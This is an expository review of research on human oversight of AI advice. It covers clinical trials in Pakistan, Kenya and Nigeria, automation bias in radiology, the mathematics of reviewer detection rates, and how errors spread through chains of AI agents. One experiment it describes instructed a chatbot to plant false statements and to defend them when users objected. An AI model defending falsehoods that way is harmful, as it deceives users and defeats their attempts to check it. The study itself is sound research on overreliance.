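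The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the missing benefit of good advice. For example, a physician who would be right 75% of the time alone might be right 90% of the time with sound advice and 62% with flawed advice. Only the drop from 75% to 62% would be harm. There is some evidence of such harm elsewhere. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong AI recommendations pushed health professionals' accuracy well below its baseline.

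Sánchez also points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. Qazi and colleagues' result does show that 20 hours of training doesn't make doctors immune to the model's errors. A follow-up trial has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians.

### Doctors who saw the outcomes

The physicians in Pakistan never learned whether their diagnoses were right. In a clinic, doctors sometimes find out, which might teach them when to stop trusting a system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments.

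Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An "AI" had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, physicians rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each type of patient.

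| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful drug (105 physicians)** | | | |
| Share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Useless drug (118 physicians)** | | | |
| Share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed them after 60 patients. Ordinary internet users had shown the same pattern in an earlier version of the study. In the first experiment, physicians' views of AI in general and of this AI's reliability did not predict how closely they followed it.

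Following the label also made it look correct. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 19 of the 30 recover, but treated only 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and saw about 14 of the 30 recover. More patients recovered in the first group only because more of them got the drug. To discover this, the physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

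Even a physician who did so had fairly weak evidence. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone could produce a gap in recovery rates of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction. The outcomes therefore couldn't rule out a moderate real difference between the groups, and a physician with good reason to trust the label could sensibly have kept trusting it. Vinas and colleagues accept that deference may have been reasonable here. Nobody had told the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and they had no knowledge of the disease with which to check its label.

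The second experiment is harder to excuse, because the physicians rated a useless drug as fairly effective. But the AI label explains at most part of that mistake, the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings. People often overrate a treatment when most patients would recover anyway, and the experiment had no group without labels for comparison. Some physicians may also have taken "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% and close to the ratings from the "highly sensitive" group.

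Neither experiment used a language model or any other working AI. The participants were people on a survey website who said they were doctors, and they knew only each patient's label. The result is a warning about relying on experience to correct a faulty system, because a doctor who acts on its advice mostly collects evidence that seems to support it.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists have more information to judge by, because they can look at the image themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI system, but that the researchers had written. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

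The radiologists had to place each mammogram in a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists did so 81.3% and 24.8% of the time, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. The very experienced group caught over twice as many of the errors as the inexperienced group, but still missed more than half.

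These figures also compare good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice. A smaller study that Sánchez reviews does include an unaided comparison, for errors of omission. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. They could find many of these cancers on their own but apparently passed over them when the AI didn't mark them. The size of the drop is very uncertain because the study had only ten readers and used a set of cases chosen to contain many errors.

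The mistake may have little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. If that holds generally, a hospital that replaced a model with a confident specialist would face a similar problem, though a specialist gives far fewer opinions in a day.

### Outside medicine

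Liu and colleagues observed 77 participants using a chatbot with planted errors. The researchers put 11 false statements in its summary of a scientific article and 20 in its advice on a trip to Copenhagen, and told it to justify them if anyone objected. For example, it might claim that sneezing flushes out cells, when the article said particulates. A participant who asked the chatbot to check itself got a plausible defence of the mistake.

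Each participant did the survival ranking task once with the chatbot and once without, so the researchers could compare aided and unaided scores. The trial in Pakistan lacked this useful control. The comparison is imperfect, though, because one ranking concerned the moon and the other a desert.

On the trip task, participants who let many errors through typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, compared with one to three times for those who let few through. Several of the more careful participants said they had formed an idea of the answer before consulting the chatbot, and one had "a rough outline in my mind". On the ranking task, some participants who relied heavily on the chatbot switched between it and the answer sheet three or four times in ten seconds, apparently copying one item at a time.

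These signs might let software detect overreliance as it happens, but they don't show what causes it. People who read the task first may be more careful in general or may know more about the subject, in which case making everyone else read first would achieve little. Some of the patterns also come from very few people, such as the rapid switching, which came from a cluster of seven.

Anthis and colleagues studied how people respond after seeing a tool make errors. They showed some participants a diagram tool's failures on the simplest diagrams and others its failures on the most complex, then had them bid to use the tool. They expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, because a tool that fails at something easy seems unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. But participants learned which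 diagrams had failed, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed the failures on their own.

Participants in an experiment also know they are being studied. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 real exchanges in which a user replied to a model's answer. Some came from conversations that people had shared publicly, and others from people who had agreed to be recorded. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these, and continued without doing either in the rest.

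We can't tell from the 28.7% figure how often users noticed errors, because nobody knows which answers were wrong. If one in five was wrong, users could have questioned all of the wrong answers or none of them and still produced the same figure. The data also leave out users who took the answer and left without replying, and they count users who checked a fact elsewhere without mentioning it and then carried on as having accepted the answer. The study is better evidence about how much information users have for checking answers. Almost 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address, though some sources that users saw on screen may be missing from the records.

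### What makes errors easier to catch

Relevant expertise seems to help people notice the model's errors. The evidence includes the mammography results and a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers judged these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Nine readers are too few to establish that experts are safe from this bias, particularly since the AI's errors also misled very experienced radiologists in the mammography study.

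A medical degree did not protect the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, which used an invented disease that nobody could know anything about. People are probably better at noticing a model's errors when they could have answered the question without help. Overreliance would then be worst among the people who gain most from a model, because they are the least able to recognise a wrong answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain.

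How hard an answer is to check also matters. A lawyer can expose an invented court case with one search, but a doctor who doubts a diagnosis may have to repeat most of the reasoning behind it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to false answers. People relied less on wrong answers that contained a visible inconsistency or came with sources, which give the reader somewhere to look. Explanations alone may only make an answer feel complete, and they could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

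Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the experiments measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly. So when someone accepts a wrong answer, it is usually unclear whether they never suspected it, suspected it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. A hospital would need a different remedy in each case. Providing sources, for example, helps a doctor who doubts an answer but has little time to check it, but does little if the doctor never doubted the answer.

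There is much less evidence about whether more time helps people notice errors. The physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case, more than many clinics allow, and flawed advice still misled them. Liu and colleagues cite one study of decisions under time pressure, by Swaroop and colleagues, which found that people who overrelied on AI used the available types of AI help differently from those who did not. None of the planted-error experiments described here randomly assigned people different amounts of time, so they can't show how many more errors people would catch with an extra five minutes.

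It is equally unclear how difficulty affects whether people notice errors. A hard case should make a wrong answer harder to recognise, but it might also make people more suspicious. The diagram experiment varied difficulty but didn't measure detection. Most of the medical experiments did measure it, but they didn't vary difficulty in a controlled way.

### When errors are rare

In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, and in the mammography study 12 of 40 were. Researchers plant this many errors because a physician who reviews six cases with a 1% error rate will probably see none. Such experiments can establish that trained people fall for wrong advice, and can compare different kinds of reviewer or error under the same conditions. But a hospital can't use them to estimate what share of errors its own reviewers will miss.

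The total loss also depends on how often the model is wrong. By the estimate above, each flawed recommendation lowered physicians' scores on that case by about 28 points. If only one recommendation in 50 were wrong, their average score would fall by about half a point, and the model's help on the other 49 cases could easily make up for that.

People may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Experiments on visual search have repeatedly found that people miss targets more often when they are rare. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) cites earlier work on weapons in luggage and abnormalities in medical images, and reports that people also often miss rare hazards in brief glimpses of road scenes. Finding a wrong sentence in a fluent answer is a different task, so this is evidence by analogy. People may also become less motivated to check.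 Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who argue that organisations find it harder and more expensive to keep people vigilant as AI errors become less frequent.

Rarity would lower detection even among reviewers who never got bored. Suppose each answer gives the reviewer some feeling of suspicion, and wrong answers on average feel more suspicious than right ones. The reviewer must decide how suspicious an answer has to be before they reject it. Let *q* be the share of answers that are wrong, and let a missed error cost *k* times as much as rejecting a right answer. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the reviewer should reject an answer only when its level of suspicion is more than

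(1 − *q*) / (*kq*)

times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. With *k* = 1, this threshold is 1 when half the answers are wrong and 99 when one in 100 is. The table gives the results for a reviewer with fairly good judgement, for whom suspicion follows a bell curve and wrong answers average two standard deviations above right ones.

| Share of answers wrong | Errors per 1,000 answers | Share of errors caught | Errors accepted per 1,000 answers |
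|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 84% | 79 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 46% | 54 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10% | 9 |

The reviewer has the same ability in every row. When errors are rare, most answers that seem odd are right, so it makes sense to let them pass. If missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a right answer, the reviewer should catch 98% of errors in the first row, 85% in the second and 44% in the third. The stakes therefore matter a great deal, but detection still falls as errors become rarer.

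The table also suggests why people can disagree about the same reviewer. Someone concerned about overreliance will notice that the share of errors accepted rises from 16% to 90%. But the number of accepted errors falls from 79 to 9, so a patient is better off in the last row.

Experiments could also understate how many errors doctors catch in practice. Someone reading about an invented patient may take less care than a doctor treating a real one, and cannot examine the patient or order another test. These studies don't show whether this advantage of real practice is larger than the effect of rarity.

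### An experiment that could decide it

A better trial would vary the error rate. A hospital could mix past cases with known outcomes into doctors' ordinary work and randomly assign the doctors to receive advice that is wrong in one in two, one in 10 or one in 100 cases, or no advice. The same errors would have to appear at every rate, so that only their frequency differed. The doctors would know that some cases were tests, but not which ones. No real patient's care would depend on the test cases.

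A study of how often doctors catch a model's errors would have to be large if the errors are rare. If the model is wrong in one case in 100, doctors would need to review 20,000 cases to see 200 wrong answers. That would be enough to estimate the share they catch to within about 7 percentage points, though the estimate would be less precise if a few doctors reviewed most of the cases. Pooling cases from several hospitals would make the study more realistic, and image reading is probably the best place to start because each case takes little time.

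The important result is how often doctors are right in the one case in 100 where the model's advice is wrong, compared with colleagues who had no advice on the same cases. If the advised doctors are right about as often, they are noticing the errors, and a hospital can count their review as a safeguard. If they are right much less often, the advice is causing mistakes they would have avoided alone, and good results in experiments where half the advice is wrong would not justify relying on their review.

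## Does a person with a model do better than the model alone?

Catching some of a model's errors doesn't guarantee that review helps, because doctors also overrule correct answers. Rewriting the earlier formula for accuracy after review in terms of errors shows what happens as models improve. Let *e* be the model's error rate and, as before, let *b* be the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. Let *h* be the chance that someone who rejects a wrong answer still gets the case wrong, and *o* the chance that they replace a right answer with a wrong one. The final error rate is

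*e*[*b* + (1 − *b*)*h*] + (1 − *e*)*o*.

The first term counts the model's errors that remain after review, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer adds. Suppose a doctor accepts 60% of the model's wrong answers, reaches another wrong answer in 30% of the cases where they reject one, and changes 3% of the model's right answers to wrong ones.

| Model's error rate | Model errors that survive | Errors the doctor adds | Final error rate |
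|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.20% | 2.70% | 9.90% |
| 2% | 1.44% | 2.94% | 4.38% |

This doctor barely improves the weaker model and more than doubles the error rate of the stronger one. Review reduces errors only if

*e* > *o* / [*o* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *h*)],

which for this doctor means a model that is wrong more than about 9.7% of the time. To improve on the model with a 2% error rate, the doctor would have to spoil fewer than 6 right answers in 1,000.

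Those who favour autonomous AI assume that *o* stays high as models improve, because experts keep overriding advice they distrust. If so, the final error rate can never fall below *o*, however good the model becomes. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation, finds such a floor for experienced nurses on simple cases, the group that defers to AI least. If these nurses are right at most 70% of the time on their own, no improvement in the AI brings the team's error rate below 10%.

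Supporters of oversight have to assume that *o* is small or shrinks as people learn how good the model is. The hypothetical reviewer in the previous section behaves this way, letting more oddities pass as errors become rarer. When one answer in 100 is wrong, that reviewer spoils only about one right answer in 2,000 but catches only one error in ten, so review helps only a little. Supporters also hope to lower *b* with training and time. But a reviewer who just becomes more suspicious will reject more right answers too, so the training has to make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

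### People, models and both on written cases

In 2024 Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues published a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. According to epocrates, the median score was 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which reused the cases, gives a median of 74% for physicians who had only conventional references. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians, but giving them access to it did not significantly change their scores.

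Many of the physicians probably never saw answers as good as those GPT-4 gave alone, because they wrote their own prompts and 32% had never used generative AI before. If they had all seen those answers, and the scores were simple shares of right answers, they would have had to overturn at least one in six of the right ones. The trial is therefore good evidence that giving doctors a chatbot doesn't pass on its abilities, but weaker evidence that doctors reject correct advice when they see it.

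In the 2024 pooled analysis behind Emanuel and colleagues' argument, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved performance where people were better than the AI and reduced it where the AI was better.

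Few of these experiments can have used anything like today's chatbots, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The comparison is also demanding, because whichever side scored higher in an experiment may have done so partly by luck, and a hospital has to choose between them before it knows which will do better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reanalysed the same studies, attributes the poor average to too little attention to human learning in the experiments. A doctor who works with one model for months may learn its weaknesses, which a participant who uses it for an hour can't. But feedback alone doesn't guarantee learning, since the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study saw the outcome after every patient and still trusted useless labels.

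Everett and colleagues suspected that a better design would help more. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its own diagnoses with the clinician's, point out where the two disagreed and comment on each. Seventy American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six cases. One group saw the model's opinion before answering, while the other answered first and could revise after seeing it.

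| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional references | 75% |
| Clinician answers first, then sees the model's opinion | 82% |
| Clinician sees the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both groups did better with the model than clinicians did without it, and the small gap between the two groups could be due to chance. The model alone scored higher than the clinicians who used it, but that difference was not significant either. However, the model's score came from only 30 responses, too few to establish that the clinicians matched it. The scoring may also have understated the model's ability, because the model suggested seven next steps in no particular order and the graders counted only the first three.

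In the group that answered first, seeing the model's opinion raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Some of the gain may have come from a second look, since nobody revised their answers without the model. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to their design. That is plausible, but their clinicians also had more experience with AI, and only 8% were new to it.

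The model's answers also moved towards the clinician's. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% where the model had gone first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the clinician's answer, but it still influenced the list. A doctor who states a view before asking the model for a second opinion may therefore get one that is less independent than it looks.

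The Hindustan Times article reports an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI working alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which attributes the analysis to Liu et al., adds that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

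Some combinations of people and models do outperform either alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written cases in which pooling the answers of several people and several models produced the best diagnoses. The people and the models made different errors, so each group could make up for the other's. The people gave their own answers instead of reviewing the models', which is closer to the independent check described in the section on monoculture than to a doctor approving a model's draft.

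People may also be better suited to editing a model's output than to judging it, because an editor can improve an explanation a little at a time, while a reviewer who overrules a diagnosis either corrects it or makes it wrong. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of their ratings were high for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65% for text by physicians alone and 53% for text by AI alone.

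All of these studies score answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers mostly measured short-term performance on a task and rarely measured what happened to patients.

### The trial in Kenyan clinics

One exception is the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat most patients there without a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool read the medical record as the officer filled it in and used coloured alerts to warn of possible problems, but officers could ignore its advice.

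Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

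After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the result reverses, with the odds of failure 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). It probably reverses because the two groups' patients were split differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, officers with the tool saw 90 and officers without it saw 585.

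A simplified example shows how this can reverse a result. Treatment normally fails for 1% of patients at one clinic and 4% at another, and a tool cuts both rates by a fifth. If officers with the tool see 1,000 patients at the first clinic and 3,000 at the second, treatment fails for 2.6% of their patients. If officers without it see 3,000 at the first and 1,000 at the second, treatment fails for 1.75% of theirs.

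The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer one, but it doesn't establish a benefit. It means about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Under the same assumptions, a trial would need about 40,000 patients to confirm a 23% reduction. The results mostly rule out a large improvement, but a modest one is still possible.

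The written notes improved more clearly. Six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But the officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the note, so part of this gain may come from the model's wording. The researchers found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, unnecessary malaria drugs, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

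The family physicians also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. They rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases, unsafe or inappropriate in 42, and neutral in the rest. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

At most 82 of those 716 responses were to advice that the physicians thought neutral or bad. So in at least 634 of the 918 cases with good advice, or 69%, the physicians thought the officer's response unjustified. In most of these cases the officer presumably ignored all or part of the advice, which is underreliance. This supports Emanuel and colleagues' claim that clinicians disregard good advice. But the physicians were judging from records, and an officer may have had a reason that wasn't in the note, such as a patient who couldn't afford the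 test.

### An earlier study at the same clinics

The trial followed a more encouraging study of almost the same tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda Health or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that chance could explain.

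Both studies found better records but did not demonstrate a benefit to patients. In the earlier study, the tool's effect grew after Penda's managers actively encouraged clinicians to use it, whereas the trial added no incentives. When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits, its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. A model from the same company as the tool may favor the same kind of note, which is a reason to prefer the physicians' figure.

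The earlier study also helps explain why reducing errors may not measurably improve patients' health. Its figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in about 55% of visits, yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial, so most errors evidently did no harm that anyone recorded within two weeks. If every failure resulted from such an error, and all errors were equally dangerous, preventing 13% of the errors would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 130,000 patients. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Bilal Mateen, who worked on the trial, gave a similar figure of 139,000 for a meaningful difference.

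### Doctors who examined the same patients

Both Kenyan studies judged the quality of care largely from written records. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) checked whether doctors who had met the patients would agree. Between January and May 2025, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each worker wrote a care plan, then revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician then independently examined the patient, treated them and later rated both plans without knowing which was which.

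The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. For 95% of patients, they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in only about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found that the revised plans had slightly fewer missing medicines but more useless tests.

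Abaluck and colleagues had academic physicians review the records of 59 of these patients, chosen mainly because the first physician had seen a serious problem or a large change between the two plans.

| Who judged the 59 patients' plans | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians reading the records | 63% | 16 points lower |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 93% | 4 points lower (could be chance) |

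Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's comments led health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians gave them more credit for this than the physicians on site did. The academic physicians may have been right, since they had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The physicians on site may instead have doubted that the patient would keep taking the drugs, or thought the extra treatment did nothing for the problem the patient came in with.

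Laboratory tests gave a more objective check on three conditions. The model's advice led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia. Only one was positive, although about 11% of the patients screened for anaemia had it. One of the 15 added tests for urinary infection was positive. In one case the model advised waiting for a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test and kept the drug, and the patient did have malaria.

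The study also measured how well the health workers sorted good advice from bad. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify whether each suggestion would move the plan closer to the physician's or further from it. About 53% would have moved it closer and 35% further away. The workers followed 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones. They rejected about two-thirds of the advice almost regardless of its quality, so their trust had hardly any of what Lee and See call specificity.

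The Nigerian model could have been as good as the Kenyan one, although these figures look much worse than the Kenyan ones, where physicians approved 92% of the alerts. The Kenyan figure covers only the most serious alerts, and the physicians who judged them saw only the records. The Nigerian figure covers every suggestion and treats one physician's plan as correct, although two good doctors may treat the same patient differently.

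### Why success on written cases may not reach patients

A written case already contains the history, examination and test results that someone thought relevant, whereas in a clinic someone has to discover them first. If a health worker forgets to ask about a symptom, a model that reads only the worker's note has no information about it, and neither does a reviewer who later reads the same note.

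Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the missing information mattered by giving the model the physician's observations in place of the health worker's. Its advice on tests came somewhat closer to the physician's decisions, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from them. Missing information therefore explains only part of the problem. The model may have interpreted the same facts differently from the physician, or the physician's note may also have left some facts out.

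Better decisions can also help patients in ways that a trial with a short follow-up will often miss. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom the Kenyan clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought had a cold. The tool flagged his raised heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the warning, the boy would probably have recovered from his cold, and a 14-day follow-up might have recorded a success. One case can't show how often this happens, and Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful only about half the time.

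More accurate diagnoses may also fail to improve patients' health. A correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient who can't pay for the medicine, and many infections clear up whatever the clinician decides.

### What newer models would change

These trials all used models that are now old. The two American trials used versions of GPT-4, and the Kenyan clinics used GPT-4o. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because officers find it hard to act on advice that arrives after they have explained the plan to the patient. Slower reasoning models may score higher on test cases but still be less useful in a ten-minute visit. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer models to reason better.

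A better model should give better advice, which would widen the gap between clinicians with AI and those without it, and leave less for a reviewer to correct. But a better model helps only if people use its advice. In Kenya, physicians already approved 92% of the alerts they examined, yet officers fully followed fewer than one in five. Perfect advice would have changed at most the other 8% of the examined alerts, although a better model might also have noticed problems that GPT-4o missed.

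Neither the Kenyan trial nor the Nigerian study tested the model deciding alone, so they can't show whether a clinician improves on its decisions. The two American trials compared a model alone with doctors using it, and adding the doctor did not raise the diagnostic score. But these trials used written cases, so the question is still open for real patients.

The Nigerian design could help answer this question safely. The model could interview the patient and write its own care plan. The physician could then rate that plan without knowing its source, alongside the plans the health worker wrote before and after the advice. Because a physician examines and treats every patient anyway, no patient's care would depend on the model's plan.

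## Do errors grow or shrink as outputs pass from step to step?

The clinical trials each tested a single handoff, from a model to a clinician. An agent often works through dozens of steps, and each step may use the result of the one before. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to arrange a patient's follow-up care, each step is right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are unrelated, all 50 steps succeed about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If a check after every step catches and corrects four in five mistakes, the error rate per step falls to 0.2% and the success rate rises to about 90%.

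A single check at the end would do about as well, at 92%, if it repaired four in five faulty results. But it would have to find one mistake among 50 steps, and by then the agent might already have cancelled an appointment or sent a letter. Early checks are useful mainly because the mistake is still easy to find and undo.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to ask how long a task a model can manage. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of a flawless run falls to *s* after about

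ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

steps. A model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of a flawless run at 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time at 693. On a test of single questions the two would look almost equally good. For a 95% chance of a flawless run, the limits are only about 5 steps and 51.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words with a number for each, then asking them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but by the 15th turn even the best in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Models made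 more new mistakes when their history contained more errors, and this happened with larger models too.

Models that reason before they answer largely avoided this problem. In 2025 GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 such steps in one go, so a constant error rate may be a fair approximation for current models on simple work. The third assumption is often too pessimistic, because an agent that runs faulty code usually gets an error message and can try again. The assumption is more realistic for wrong facts, which produce no error message.

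Another way to make each step more reliable is to ask several models and take the majority answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the agent company Lyzr, calculates that five answers, each with a 5% error rate, produce a wrong majority only about 0.1% of the time. That would raise the chance that all 50 steps of a task succeed from 8% to 94%. This holds only if the errors are independent. If all five models share one in five of their errors, the majority is wrong about 1.1% of the time, and all 50 steps succeed only 59% of the time.

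### A model of how a falsehood spreads

A chain is the simplest arrangement of agents. In other arrangements, several agents read one another's messages, so a false claim can reach an agent by more than one route and return to the agent that started it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this spread with mathematics that epidemiologists use for infections.

They treat the agents as a network with a link from one agent to another wherever the second reads the first one's output. An agent has "adopted" a false claim if its own output states the claim or depends on it. The adoption probability β is the chance that reading one agent that holds the claim leads another to adopt it in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, for instance because it checks a source. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i*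 holds the claim in round *t*, then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))].

The first part covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that did not hold it and picks it up from at least one of the agents *j* it reads.

While few agents hold the claim, its spread multiplies by about 1 − δ + βρ each round, where ρ is the network's spectral radius. The claim therefore grows at first if βρ is greater than δ. To see what the spectral radius means, imagine that each agent forwards every message it receives to everyone who reads its output. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of messages multiplies per round in the long run. (Formally, it is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom.)

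If four agents all read one another, each message becomes three in the next round, so the spectral radius is 3. Suppose instead that one manager exchanges messages with three workers who cannot see each other's work. A message from the manager becomes three, and each worker sends one back. The number of messages triples every two rounds, so the spectral radius is √3, or about 1.73. The table shows the results for β = 0.2 and δ = 0.3.

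| Four agents | Spectral radius | Early growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| All read one another | 3 | × 1.30 |
| One manager, three workers | 1.73 | × 1.05 |
| One-way chain | 0 | × 0.70 |

With the same agents, a false claim would spread quickly in the first network and slowly in the second. In the second network, raising the recovery rate from 0.3 to 0.35 would be enough to make the claim's reach shrink.

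The last row is misleading. In a one-way chain, messages stop at the last agent, so the spectral radius is zero, as it is in any workflow where information only moves forwards. The growth condition then can't hold if agents have any chance of recovering. But a fault can still reach the end of the chain. If each handoff passes it on with probability 0.92, it survives four handoffs 72% of the time.

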